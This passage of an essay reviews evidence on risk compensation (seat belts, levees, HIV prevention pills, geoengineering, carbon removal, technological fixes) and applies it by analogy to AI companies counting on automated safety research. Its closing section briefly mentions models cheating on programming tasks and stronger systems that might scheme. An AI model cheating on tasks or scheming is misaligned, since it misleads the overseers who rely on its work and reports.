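They then looked only at changes in belt use caused by new laws. States passed these laws at different times, mostly for political reasons that had little to do with recent deaths. Laws with secondary enforcement raised belt use by about 11 percentage points. Laws with primary enforcement, which lets police stop a car just because someone isn't wearing a belt, raised it by about 22 points. By this method, a 1% increase in belt use cut deaths among people in cars by about 0.13% and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among people outside them.

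That result does not rule out a small offset. Cohen and Einav's margin of error for people outside cars runs from 0.28% fewer deaths to 0.20% more. If the true effect is at the worst end of that range, raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would cause about 270 more deaths a year outside cars and prevent 1,500 to 3,000 inside them. The added deaths would offset between 9% and 18% of the lives saved.

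The US government had expected the same increase in belt use to save 5,536 lives a year, about twice as many as Cohen and Einav's highest estimate. Cohen and Einav attribute the gap to the government's method, which estimated belt use from drivers in fatal crashes, while surveys of ordinary traffic gave a different rate. A shortfall from an official forecast is therefore poor evidence of risk compensation, since the forecast itself may have been wrong.

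In one version of their analysis, Cohen and Einav found that deaths outside cars rose by about 9% after states passed laws with primary enforcement, and they could not explain why. When Anderson, Liang and Sabia repeated the analysis with data up to 2019 in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022), the rise was no longer statistically significant. In their main estimates, primary laws cut deaths inside cars by 5 to 9% and had no detectable effect on deaths outside them. But when they gave populous states more weight, most versions of the analysis showed more deaths outside cars after a state moved from secondary to primary enforcement. So some drivers may be compensating, but not nearly enough to cancel the laws' benefit.

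This is hard to reconcile with the psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of "risk homeostasis". Wilde held that people keep their risk at a level they have chosen. If so, seat belts would save no lives in the long run unless people also came to want less risk. His supporters point to Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Casualties fell sharply while drivers were nervous, and accident rates returned to their old level within about a year. But this shows drivers relaxing as an unfamiliar situation became familiar, which doesn't require a fixed target for risk.

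Several studies in Vrolix's review found that drivers compensate more for equipment that prevents crashes, such as antilock brakes, than for equipment that reduces injuries, such as airbags. This may be because drivers can feel better brakes in everyday driving, while most never have an airbag deploy.

### Levees

Seat-belt studies can detect a change in driving within a few years. A levee, an embankment that stops a river or the sea from flooding low ground, can change what people build over several decades.

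The American geographer Gilbert White described the problem in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), where he wrote that "flood losses are largely acts of man". He objected to the government's heavy reliance on dams and levees, because they encouraged people to move onto land that would still flood occasionally. Researchers now call this the levee effect.

In this invented example, a levee cuts a town's chance of flooding from 10% a year to 1%, and any flood that gets past it destroys every house:

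| Case | Chance of a flood per year | Houses destroyed in a flood | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 10% | 100 | 10 houses |
| Levee, town stays the same size | 1% | 100 | 1 house |
| Levee, town grows to 500 houses | 1% | 500 | 5 houses |
| Levee, town grows to 1,500 houses | 1% | 1,500 | 15 houses |

With 500 houses, the town still loses less on average than it did without the levee, but its worst flood does five times as much damage. With 1,500 houses, its average loss is higher too. The levee stops small floods in both cases, so residents have little to remind them of the danger. There is a 74% chance that no flood gets past the levee in its first 30 years, so a researcher who counted losses over that period would probably conclude that it had worked perfectly.

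The new houses have value too, and a town might reasonably accept some extra danger to grow, but the people who decide on the growth often don't bear the loss. Raymond Burby's *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (2006) examines this problem. After a hurricane flooded parts of New Orleans in 1965, the federal government set out to build a larger levee system. Protecting existing property accounted for only 21% of the benefits officials used to justify the project. The other 79% came from new development the levees would make possible, so the government was counting the levee effect as a benefit.

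Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80% of New Orleans in 2005. The levee effect helps explain why so many homes stood in the water's path, but not why the defences failed. Some floodwalls broke before the water reached the height they were supposed to withstand, which was an engineering failure.

Burby describes incentives that fit moral hazard in the strict sense. Local governments collect taxes from new neighbourhoods, and developers sell the houses and leave, but much of the cost of a flood falls on residents, federal insurance and disaster relief. He found lower insured flood losses per resident in states that required local governments to plan for hazards such as floods, so the response to a levee depends partly on policy.

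*Reversal of the Levee Effect Towards Sustainable Floodplain Management* (Ding et al., 2023) looked for the effect beyond the single case of New Orleans by comparing how fast towns across the United States spread before and after levees were built. Urban growth on the protected floodplains sped up by roughly 60%, compared with roughly 30% in the surrounding counties. Governments may build levees where they already expect growth, so the levees probably did not cause the whole difference. The comparison also measures construction rather than later flood losses, so it can't give the size of the offset.

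### Pills that prevent HIV

Pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, is medicine that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. Some doctors and officials worried that people on PrEP would stop using condoms, which would cancel part of the benefit.

The early trials could not test this well. In 2010, Grant and colleagues reported a large trial in which 2,499 men and transgender women took either PrEP or a placebo. The PrEP group had 44% fewer infections, and both groups reported less risky sex than before. But participants did not know whether they were taking the real drug, so they had little reason to feel protected.

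In 2016, McCormack and colleagues published a more realistic trial from England, with 544 men who have sex with men. They offered PrEP to one group immediately and to the other after a year, and everyone knew which group they were in. Three people in the immediate group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the delayed group, an 86% reduction after adjusting for length of follow-up. Other sexually transmitted infections were about equally common in both groups. However, 21% of the immediate group reported receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners, compared with 12% of the delayed group, so some users probably took more risk.

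An Australian study by Traeger and colleagues (2019) found a larger change. Among 1,378 PrEP users with earlier test results, other sexually transmitted infections rose by 41% after they joined the programme. PrEP users see a clinic regularly, and more testing finds more infections. Adjusting for this reduced the increase to 12%. The study had no comparison group without PrEP, so some of the remaining increase might have happened anyway.

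*Give PrEP a chance* argues that risk compensation is the wrong way to think about PrEP. It traces the idea to Peltzman and says later work proved his results "erroneous". Peltzman's claim of a complete offset has held up badly, but that doesn't show how PrEP users behave. The article is more persuasive when it separates risk compensation from disinhibition, in which someone stops caring about a danger, as a drunk person might. By contrast, a PrEP user who gives up condoms because the pill protects him still cares about HIV.

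Much of the disagreement arises because each side measures different outcomes. HIV infections fell steeply in the English trial even though some participants took more risk, because PrEP also protects against HIV during sex without a condom. A user's overall benefit may be smaller if syphilis and gonorrhoea are included, since PrEP doesn't prevent either. Studies that find compensation in condom use and studies that find a large benefit against HIV can therefore both be right.

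### When people compensate

Hedlund, an American road-safety researcher, reviewed the evidence in a lecture in 2000 and asked when people "use up" the safety that a measure gives them. He proposed four conditions, which Vrolix sets out:

- **Visibility:** people notice the measure.
- **Effect:** it changes how they do the task, or how safe they feel.
- **Motivation:** they have something to gain by behaving differently.
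- **Control:** nobody is controlling their behaviour tightly enough to stop them.

Hedlund expects little compensation if any of these four conditions is missing. Compensation becomes more likely when all four hold, but the conditions don't predict its size. Masliah (2018), in *Risk Compensation*, uses the same list and concludes that people who adapt usually reduce the benefit of a safety measure without eliminating it.

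Nobody appears to have tested these conditions on AI companies, so applying them to a company that expects automated safety research is reasoning by analogy. The analogy is loose, because drivers and PrEP users already had their protection, while the company is responding to protection it only expects to have.

The company knows about the promise of automated safety research, and may have announced it and set a date, but the value of that research is much harder to judge. A driver with new brakes learns within days how quickly the car stops, and a mistake may only dent a bumper. A company can't learn about catastrophes through this kind of practice. It could act for years as if the benefit were far larger than it is, like a town that overestimates its levee because it has not yet flooded.

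It is less clear whether the promise affects the company in Hedlund's sense. AI agents have already changed how OpenAI and Anthropic do research, but working faster does not necessarily make anyone feel safer. Pachocki and Hubinger, who help lead that research, still describe the danger as serious. An investor or minister who has heard of the plan but knows little about its difficulties might find it more reassuring than they do.

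An AI company's motive to move faster is much stronger than a driver's. Speeding might save a driver ten minutes, while reaching the market first could gain the company billions of dollars.

A safety measure can also only make people less cautious if they were cautious to begin with. According to Vrolix, the traffic researcher Rune Elvik expects more compensation where people have already adjusted to a danger. For example, drivers who slow down on a narrow road will speed up when it is widened. Similarly, an AI developer that would race anyway has little caution to give up if it relies on AI for safety research.

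Companies also have a good deal of freedom, because many of their safety commitments are voluntary and they can often weaken one without permission. Governments can change this condition more directly than Hedlund's other three. A town that builds a levee, for example, can keep most of the protection by forbidding new houses behind it. A licensing body could likewise refuse to relax its tests for AI models until automated safety research has been shown to work.

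## Evidence from solar geoengineering and carbon removal

Climate policy is a closer analogy to automated safety research than road safety, flood protection or medicine, because governments have for years decided how fast to cut emissions while counting on remedies that do not yet exist at scale.

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting slightly more sunlight back into space. The best-known method, aerosol injection, would spread sulphur compounds high in the atmosphere, much as a large volcanic eruption does.

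Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide (CO2) out of the air and stores it, for example in new forests or underground. Climate models have relied most on growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the CO2.

In climate policy, "mitigation" means cutting emissions at their source, so mitigation deterrence here means smaller or later cuts.

### What people do after hearing about a remedy

In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) tested whether people become complacent and do less for the climate after learning about a possible remedy, aerosol injection. They gave €10 each to 658 people in Germany, who could keep the money or spend it on carbon offsets. Each €1 offset paid for a 50 kg cut in CO2.

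Everyone first read a short text about climate change. One group also read about aerosol injection and its risks. Another read more about future climate change, so that the researchers could tell whether a longer text alone made a difference.

People who had read only the short text bought 4.00 offsets on average, those who had read the longer climate text bought 4.22, and those who had read about aerosol injection bought 4.59. These gaps could be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for education, attitudes and other differences, the aerosol group bought 0.77 more offsets than the short-text group, a statistically significant gap.

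In *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) object that Merk and colleagues adjusted for answers people gave after reading the texts. If the aerosol text changed those answers, the adjustment could distort the result. Without the adjustment, the data are consistent with anything from about 0.1 fewer offsets to 1.3 more. This range suggests that the text reduced offsetting little, if at all, but it doesn't establish that the text increased it.

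People might do more because news of such a drastic plan alerts them to how serious climate change is, as the legal scholar Jesse Reynolds suggested in 2015. In the German experiment, 42% of those who read about aerosol injection said it had made them more alarmed about climate change, and 3% said it had made them less alarmed. But people whose alarm had not changed also bought more offsets. Merk and colleagues think that many disliked aerosol injection and wanted to make it unnecessary.

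Experiments in the United States have given mixed results. *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2021) found that people given information about geoengineering were more likely to support a national carbon tax. The increase came from people with egalitarian and communitarian views.

In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) ran a larger experiment with 2,284 Americans and hid its purpose by including texts on abortion and gene editing. Participants earned up to 30 pence in a quiz and could give it to one of three charities. The climate charity was chosen by 15.4% of those who read about solar geoengineering, 14.3% of those who read about ordinary ways to cut emissions, and 14.8% of those who read nothing about the climate. Clicks on a climate petition, support for a carbon tax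 and plans to cut personal emissions did not differ significantly between the groups either.

The data rule out a change of 5 percentage points or more in the share of people donating to the climate charity. A smaller drop is possible, and a drop of 2.5 points would mean losing about a sixth of the donors.

The largest test, *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation* (Merk and Wagner, 2024), showed messages to about 340,000 people on Facebook and measured whether they supported a large American environmental charity. Mentioning solar geoengineering or carbon removal made little difference to their support, except when the message or the messenger was extreme.

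The way a technological fix is described may affect support for emission cuts more than the prospect of the fix itself. Raimi and colleagues reported in 2019 that Americans became less supportive of emission cuts after reading a very optimistic account of aerosol injection, which suggested that "we wouldn't have to do much more". According to Antoan and colleagues, a more moderate account in the same study had no such effect. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo instead interpret the study as showing that support fell under every description, though the size and significance of the drop varied.

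Antoan and colleagues then tested a balanced text on 2,509 Americans. The text did not significantly change average support for eight climate policies, but readers became slightly less confident that technology could solve global warming without large emission cuts. They also worried more that delay would force the world to use unproven and harmful technologies.

Based on this evidence, a company is more likely to make people complacent if it announces a date for an automated AI researcher without also mentioning its difficulties. OpenAI's announcement of its research intern appeared on the same day as its chief scientist's warning about alignment, so the two together are closer to the balanced text.

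Fewer studies have tested whether learning about carbon removal weakens support for emission cuts, and their results conflict. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found in 2017 that it could, by making climate change seem less threatening. Hart and colleagues found no such effect in a 2022 study in which the comparison group also read a text about climate change.

Most of these experiments find little or no complacency among the public. But they measure how people react to a page of text, usually within minutes, and the participants don't set national targets. Merk and colleagues note that policymakers and interest groups might respond differently.

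### When leaders expect others to slacken

Several researchers have studied group decisions using a "disaster game", which Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024) describe in their book *Climate Games*. Each player receives real money and will probably lose it in a simulated disaster unless the group contributes enough to prevent one, but each would prefer that the others pay.

In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) added a "policymaker" who decides whether the group uses geoengineering. The other players, called "citizens", decide how much to contribute to ordinary mitigation. Geoengineering helps, but the group still needs the citizens' contributions.

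The citizens kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But the policymakers expected them to stop and so did not use it, even though using it would have made everyone better off.

For example, suppose citizens contribute 50 units of protection and geoengineering would add 20. The policymaker rejects geoengineering because she expects it to make citizens cut their contribution to 25, which would lower the total from 50 to 45. But the citizens would have kept contributing 50, so her decision leaves the group with 50 units instead of 70.

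Cherry and colleagues (2022) found an even more favourable response in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*. Players in their game spent more on mitigation, on average, when they had the option of using solar geoengineering. This could be another case of people working to avoid needing an unattractive remedy.

AI developers could make the same mistake as the policymakers. A company that kept automated research tools from its safety staff, for fear that they would work less hard, might lose the tools' help and gain nothing in return. But players in these games know the rules and have geoengineering available, whereas AI companies don't yet know whether automated research can solve the hard parts of alignment. The games are therefore better evidence of how people act when they have a remedy than of how they act while waiting for one.

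### How climate models came to count on removal

Governments often base climate policy on integrated assessment models, which are computer models of the economy, the energy system and the climate. Researchers commonly use them to find the cheapest way to meet a temperature target. The target implies a carbon budget, the total CO2 that the world can still emit.

Carbon removal would let the world exceed its carbon budget for some decades and take the excess out of the air later. When modellers allow this, the cheapest path usually combines slower emission cuts now with a great deal of removal in the second half of the century.

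In a 2018 report by the UN's climate panel, scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot involve removing 71 to 281 billion tonnes of carbon by 2100, or roughly 6 to 26 years of today's CO2 emissions. Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters were among the researchers who questioned in 2016 whether removal on this scale was feasible, and they considered it unethical to rely on it.

Later removal looks cheap in these models partly because of discounting, which gives future costs less weight than present ones. Suppose a country can avoid a tonne of CO2 today for $100 or remove it in 50 years for $200. The $200 counts as about $17 today at a discount rate of 5% a year, $46 at 3%, and $122 at 1%. Waiting therefore looks much cheaper than acting now at 5%, but more expensive at 1%.

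Grant and colleagues (2021) measured how much these choices matter in *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios*. They asked one model for the cheapest way to keep warming to about 1.75 °C, with and without carbon removal. Their results for 2030, in billions of tonnes of CO2 a year, were:

| Discount rate | Emissions in 2030 if removal will be available | Emissions in 2030 if it won't |
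|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.1 | 10.7 |
| 3% | 24.2 | 11.4 |
| 5% | 28.6 | 12.1 |

The discount rate matters much more when carbon removal is available, because without it the world can't put off much of the work. At a 5% rate, similar to the high rates common in such models, counting on removal more than doubles the emissions the model allows in 2030.

These scenarios also assume that everyone knows in advance whether carbon removal will work. When Grant and colleagues instead gave removal a 20% chance of failing, the best level of emissions in 2030 fell from 28.6 billion tonnes to about 12 billion, almost the same as if removal were certain to fail.

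A one-in-five risk has such a large effect because the world can't later change how much it emitted in the 2020s. If it cuts emissions slowly during that decade and carbon removal then fails, no pathway in the model meets both the 1.75 °C target and the world's demand for energy. A 2 °C target leaves more room to catch up, so the same risk matters less.

The self-interested developer in the earlier valley example would go ahead if a safety technique was even slightly more likely to work than to fail. A planner who has to meet the climate target in every outcome can't accept those odds. How much prevention an uncertain remedy should replace therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can recover if the remedy fails.

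The models show how carbon removal can change the cheapest path to an emissions target, but it is harder to know how much the models have changed real policy. One 2017 study modeled ways for the European Union to cut its emissions by 80% between 1990 and 2050. Including bioenergy with carbon storage reduced the cut in buildings' emissions from 87% to 36%, and the cut in industry's emissions from 78% to 65%. A government that followed this path might require less insulation in new houses, many of which would still be standing long after 2050.

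Grant and colleagues say that model scenarios have strongly influenced how policymakers think about climate strategy. That is plausible, but we can't infer from it what targets governments would have chosen if modellers had left out carbon removal. Many governments had other reasons to put off expensive emissions cuts.

An earlier promise, carbon capture and storage, affected decisions more directly. According to Green Alliance's *Wishful thinking about carbon removal is slowing down climate action* (2020), governments for years approved new coal power plants on condition that they were "carbon capture and storage ready", meaning that the owners could add the equipment to capture CO2 later. Critics have a similar fear about AI, that a developer might release a system now on the understanding that the means of making it safe will follow.

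Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson, who study mitigation deterrence, have described carbon removal as one in a series of technological promises. Engineers have also promised fusion power for decades, and they still usually place it 30 to 50 years away.

### How much prevention could the promise displace?

In *Quantifying the potential scale of mitigation deterrence from greenhouse gas removal techniques*, McLaren (2020) considers three ways that counting on carbon removal could lead to extra carbon in the air by 2100, and estimates how much.

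If planners schedule smaller emission cuts because they expect carbon removal to make up the difference, and the removal never arrives, more carbon stays in the atmosphere than they planned for. The substitution does not cause this harm if removal works.

In a rebound, the effort to remove carbon causes new emissions. For example, companies can pump captured CO2 into old oilfields to force out more oil. Producing each extra barrel stores about 82 kg of carbon underground but leads to emissions of 117 to 155 kg.

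Imagined offsets arise when more people rely on carbon removal than it can serve. McLaren gives the example of volunteers planting trees that should absorb 100 tonnes of carbon. The volunteers, the organisers, the landowner and a buyer of carbon credits might each feel entitled to emit another 100 tonnes. Each might be acting reasonably, but together they would emit 400 extra tonnes, while the trees would absorb only 100.

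His estimates, in billions of tonnes of carbon, are:

| Source of extra carbon | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution and failure | 50 | 156 | 229 |
| Rebounds | 25 | 71 | 134 |
| Imagined offsets | 297 | 216 | 182 |
| Total | 371 | 444 | 545 |

With a mid-range estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon, these totals would add 0.6 to 0.9 °C of warming. The figure of up to 1.4 °C in McLaren's abstract combines his highest total with the strongest response in the range he used.

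He calls this a "plausible worst case", and its assumptions are severe. For substitution and failure, he assumes that 70% of the promised removal replaces emission cuts and that none of it is ever delivered. The 70% comes from comparing model scenarios with different amounts of removal.

For imagined offsets, he starts with the emission cuts that would cost more than $100 per tonne of CO2, because supporters often say removal will be cheaper than that. These cuts total 543 billion tonnes of carbon. He subtracts the emissions that the carbon budget still allows and the removal already planned, then assumes that nobody makes the remaining cuts. The low column has the largest figure in this row because less planned removal leaves more of these expensive cuts to abandon.

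This assumption accounts for 80% of the low total and a third of the high one, and it is not based on data about how people behave. McLaren's figures are therefore better read as an estimate of how much prevention could be deterred than as a forecast of how much people will give up. He also leaves out ways carbon removal could encourage emission cuts, such as making an ambitious target look achievable.

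Grant and colleagues get a smaller figure from a scenario in which planners cut emissions slowly every decade because they expect large-scale carbon removal in the next, but it never arrives. By 2100 the world has exceeded its carbon budget by more than 400 billion tonnes of CO2 (about 110 billion tonnes of carbon) and is about 0.3 °C warmer than planned. That excess is well within McLaren's range for substitution and failure alone. Much of the gap between the two estimates comes from rebounds and imagined offsets, which are the hardest to measure.

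### The case for counting on a remedy

Doing less mitigation can be reasonable. In Grant and colleagues' scenarios, meeting the 1.75 °C target costs about 1% of world income over the century with carbon removal and about 3% without it. Without removal, the cost would peak at 5 to 6% in the mid-2030s, and much of it could fall on poor households. If removal were certain to work, slower emissions cuts might free money for other urgent needs.

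Researchers who warn about mitigation deterrence don't necessarily want to abandon carbon removal. Markusson and McLaren write that there is little or no hope of avoiding harmful climate change without a good deal of carbon removal, but they also warn that placing hope in it is likely to delay emission cuts. McLaren likewise says that his estimates are no reason to reduce research into removal. Automated safety research may similarly be both necessary and a source of delay.

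Gernot Wagner, who worked on the Facebook experiment, told Anthropocene in *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024) that every climate technology carries some "green moral hazard". If so, the hazard alone isn't a reason to reject any one of them. *Green moral hazards* (2022) argues that opponents of solar geoengineering should use the attention it attracts to talk about the underlying problem. For example, they could say that if scientists are seriously discussing putting sulphur in the stratosphere, the world should cut its emissions faster.

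Research can also dispel false hope in a technology. Some scientists once hoped to remove CO2 by adding iron to the ocean to make algae grow, but critics feared that field trials would create moral hazard. According to *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* (Issues in Science and Technology), more than a dozen trials instead cast doubt on whether the method worked and raised concerns about side effects. Policymakers and funders then turned to other methods.

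Trials of adding iron to the ocean could reveal failure because researchers could measure what happened to the carbon. Early trials of automated safety research could also reveal failure, provided that people can recognise a poor result. But it's much harder to measure whether alignment research would still apply to a far more capable system.

A remedy that might stop working can make prevention more valuable. Solar geoengineering masks some warming but leaves the CO2 in the air, so the warming would return if a programme ended. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) uses an economic model to compare programmes that are certain to continue with those that might end. If the programme is certain to continue, geoengineering reduces research into both green energy and carbon removal. If it might end, geoengineering can eventually increase research into carbon removal, and an extra tonne of CO2 can do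 more damage than it would without geoengineering.

But the encouragement can come late. In the model's main version, geoengineering reduces research on carbon removal until atmospheric CO2 reaches 706 parts per million, compared with roughly 430 today. The model is theoretical and doesn't show how governments would behave, but it suggests that a remedy's weaknesses can take a long time to bring people back to prevention.

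### Separate targets for cuts and removal

In 2019 McLaren and colleagues proposed that governments set separate targets for emission cuts and carbon removal. A single "net-zero" target only requires removal to balance the remaining emissions, so a country can meet it on paper by promising more removal and cutting emissions less.

A country that emits 100 million tonnes of CO2 a year might plan to cut 60 million and remove 40 million under a net-zero target. Under separate targets for cuts and removal, it might have to cut 90 million and remove 10 million. Both plans reach net zero if everything works. If removal fails completely, the first leaves 40 million tonnes a year and the second leaves 10 million.

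If removal does better than expected, the country could use the extra removal to justify more emissions under the single target. Separate targets would still require it to make its cuts, so the extra removal would lower the amount of CO2 in the air.

Grant and colleagues modelled a world with separate targets for emission cuts and carbon removal. It cuts emissions fast enough to limit warming to 1.75 °C without removal, then adds removal when the technology becomes available. Removing 825 billion tonnes of CO2 brings warming at the end of the century down to about 1.2 °C. This costs 20% more than the scenario with no removal and far more than using removal to replace emission cuts, so separate targets mean spending more now to make the later outcome safer.

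Someone still has to decide how large each target should be. Every plan allows for some emissions that are very hard to eliminate, such as those from certain industrial processes. McLaren warns that the promise of removal could encourage companies to claim that more of their emissions are this hard to eliminate. He therefore also wants careful checks that carbon stays in storage, and stronger government targets for emission cuts before deterrence sets in.

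A regulator could apply the same idea to AI by refusing to count future automated research towards the safety work it requires today. The regulator would face a similar argument over which work people can do now and which has to wait.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI company that plans on automated safety research is in much the same position as a government that plans on carbon removal. Both can put off expensive work because help may come later, and neither can easily make up the lost time if it doesn't. Grant and colleagues suggest that their results could apply to other technologies with an uncertain future, though they have climate technologies in mind.

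Climate policy involves nearly 200 governments and, in democracies, their voters, which is why researchers test how the public reacts to solar geoengineering and carbon removal. In AI, a few companies make most of the important decisions. Their leaders know more than the public about the weaknesses of automated safety research, but they also gain more from believing in it. These companies promise to automate safety research, build the systems to do it, and largely decide how much prevention to do in the meantime.

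Imagined offsets can occur even with fewer decision-makers, because each may do less in anticipation of the same future breakthrough. A developer might spend less on safety because it expects automated research to catch up. Its rival might do the same because it expects to copy the results, and a regulator might postpone a rule because it has heard about both plans.

The public may also be less wary of automated safety research than of aerosol injection. Many people dislike the idea of spraying sulphur into the sky, which may be why some do more for the climate after hearing about it. The experiments on carbon removal are therefore probably a better guide to how people would respond to automated safety research, but those are the experiments whose results conflict.

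AI developers also expect their remedy much sooner. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, while most carbon removal in the climate models happens after 2050. Discounting can therefore explain little of any delay in preventive AI safety work. At a rate of 5% a year, a cost 50 years away is discounted by 91%, but a cost two years away by only 9%. People will also find out sooner whether the remedy works, although they may have very little time to respond if it doesn't. A shortfall in carbon removal leaves the world a few tenths of a degree warmer, which is serious but gradual, whereas a developer that finds its safety research inadequate may already be running the dangerous system.

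The biggest difference from climate policy is that in AI, the systems that create the danger are the same ones that would do the safety research. Burning coal does not improve carbon removal, so a government can close its coal plants and pay for removal research at the same time. Every tonne of emissions it avoids is one that nobody has to remove later. McLaren's rebounds are the closest climate parallel to the AI case, since carbon capture can help an oil company produce more oil.

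A developer that stops at today's level of capability therefore gives up any safety research that only a stronger system could do. This gives the developer an argument for building stronger systems, while coal companies have no similar argument for mining more coal. The strength of the argument depends on how much of the research existing systems can do, and on whether a stronger system would reduce the danger by more than building it adds.

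## When a technical fix can replace a change in behaviour

If AI systems could make their own successors safe, developers might not need to slow down or accept outside control. Automated safety research would then be a technological fix, an engineering solution that replaces a change in behaviour or institutions. The physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the term in the 1960s while directing Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre. He thought technology could sometimes succeed where persuasion had failed, and his examples give some idea of when it does.

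### Weinberg's examples and how they fared

Weinberg (1966) argued in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* that a social problem exists because many people behave in ways that harm society, and that solving it means persuading each of them to give up something they want. An engineering project needs far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, setting up the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was fairly simple. Engineers can also tell whether they have succeeded. An H-bomb "either goes off or it doesn't", as Weinberg put it in an earlier lecture, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966).

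In his strongest example, Weinberg agreed with the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader that safer cars would reduce deaths faster than teaching people to drive carefully. This has held up well, since drivers seem to have cancelled only a small part of the benefit by taking more risks.

He called the intra-uterine device (IUD) probably the most important new fix. A woman had to accept an IUD only once, but she had to decide to take the pill every day. India was supplying 5 million IUDs a year and hoped to cut annual births from 20 million to 13 million. It still has more than 20 million births a year, though its population has almost tripled. Indian families did become much smaller, but couples relied more on sterilisation than on IUDs.

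Weinberg also expected huge nuclear-powered plants to be desalting seawater on many dry coasts within 10 to 20 years. He calculated that the energy to desalt a thousand gallons could in theory cost as little as half a cent. Cities such as Los Angeles were paying 20 to 25 cents for that much water, which seemed to leave plenty of room for other costs. Desalination did become important, especially around the Persian Gulf, but mostly without nuclear power. According to the historian Sean Johnston's *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018), President Johnson's administration did not pursue Weinberg's larger plan for nuclear complexes that would supply water, fertiliser and industry.

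His boldest example was the hydrogen bomb, which he thought might be the nearest thing to a quick fix for war because it frightened leaders into keeping the peace. In the 1990s he credited the bomb for how the Cold War ended. There has been no nuclear war, but that is weak evidence that the fix is safe. If the chance of one were 1% a year, the world would have had a 48% chance of avoiding one for the 74 years since the first hydrogen bomb test.

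### What critics objected to

After riots in the Watts district of Los Angeles in 1965, Weinberg wrote to officials proposing air conditioners for slum housing, because riots seemed to break out in hot weather. He put the cost at $40 million for about 150,000 homes. The riots had begun after police treated a Black motorist harshly, and air conditioning would have done nothing about policing, racism or poverty. Weinberg called the idea "superficial and possibly heartless", but thought it might allow time for deeper changes.

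A fix like this can be worthwhile even if, as critics often complain, it treats only the symptoms, because a symptom can be the most dangerous part of a problem. Doctors will bring down a very high fever before they know the cause. In 1968, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni defended using technology to treat the symptoms of social problems, as Newberry notes in *Technological Fix*.

A fix can also move the problem elsewhere. Weinberg acknowledged that the "green revolution", which brought higher-yielding crops to India, had put farm labourers out of work.

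The objection to technical fixes that most resembles the worry about AI is that a fix takes attention away from causes. Weinberg once cited cigarette filters as a fix that was obviously easier than persuading people to quit smoking. But many smokers drew harder on filtered cigarettes, and filters gave people who were worried about their health an alternative to quitting. The philosopher Arne Naess argued that fixes look reasonable largely because people define the problem narrowly. A filter is a sensible answer only if the problem is defined as tar in smoke rather than addiction.

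The sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer accepted that safer cars and polio vaccine were sensible fixes, because these fitted values people already held. They thought poverty was much harder to fix than Weinberg suggested. Weinberg replied that social reforms have unforeseen side effects too, and have gone wrong more often than technological fixes.

In his original article, Weinberg conceded much of the criticism. He wrote that fixes are at best temporary, create new problems and need social action to take effect. He suggested that their greatest benefit might be to buy time for social change. Automated safety research doesn't fit this defence easily, because the research itself takes time, even when machines do it.

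### Why vaccines worked better than reading lessons

In a 2008 *Nature* article, Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three rules for predicting which problems technology can fix. They compared vaccination with teaching children to read, according to Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. Researchers have worked hard on both, with very different results.

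Their first rule is that the technology itself must largely produce the solution. A vaccine acts largely on its own once it is in the body, so it prevents disease even in a badly run health system. How well a reading method works depends on the teacher, the child, the school and the home.

The effects of the fix must also be easy to judge by standards that most people accept. Vaccines have always had opponents, but the fall in disease is hard to dispute, which helps doctors, schools, insurers and governments to work together. No method of teaching reading has won lasting general acceptance, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective, even over a century.

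Finally, research helps most when it improves a standard technique that already works. The first vaccine came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom more than two centuries ago, and researchers have been improving on it since. Research on reading has no comparable technique to build on.

*A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* (Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, 2016) concludes that a technology can advance without meeting the rules and can fail despite meeting them. It points out that Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery without a body of theory or a standard technique to improve. The paper recommends using the rules to screen out unpromising options.

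In their version, experts score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a zero on any rule makes the overall score zero. One simple way to do this is to multiply the scores. A technology that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets only 0.08, although its average is 0.63. A serious weakness on one rule therefore lowers the overall score much more than it would lower an average.

### Applying the rules to automated safety research

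Sarewitz and Nelson did not write about automated safety research, so applying their rules to it extends their argument. The result depends on which safety problem the research is meant to solve. Some problems are well specified, such as reducing a model's tendency to cheat on programming tasks, which developers can measure. Whether people can trust a system far more capable than today's is a much more open question, especially when nobody can follow its work.

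For a bad behaviour that researchers can measure, a technical fix largely works on its own. Retraining changes the model itself, so every copy behaves better without its users having to do anything. But researchers don't know what would cause a much stronger system to scheme, so they can't be sure whether a technique removes the cause or only the visible signs.

Part of the danger also comes from developers' decisions about what to build and release, rather than from the model itself. Vaccinating one child makes an outbreak a little less likely for everyone else, whereas one company's well-aligned model does much less to protect people from a rival's dangerous model, unless someone uses the aligned model for defence.

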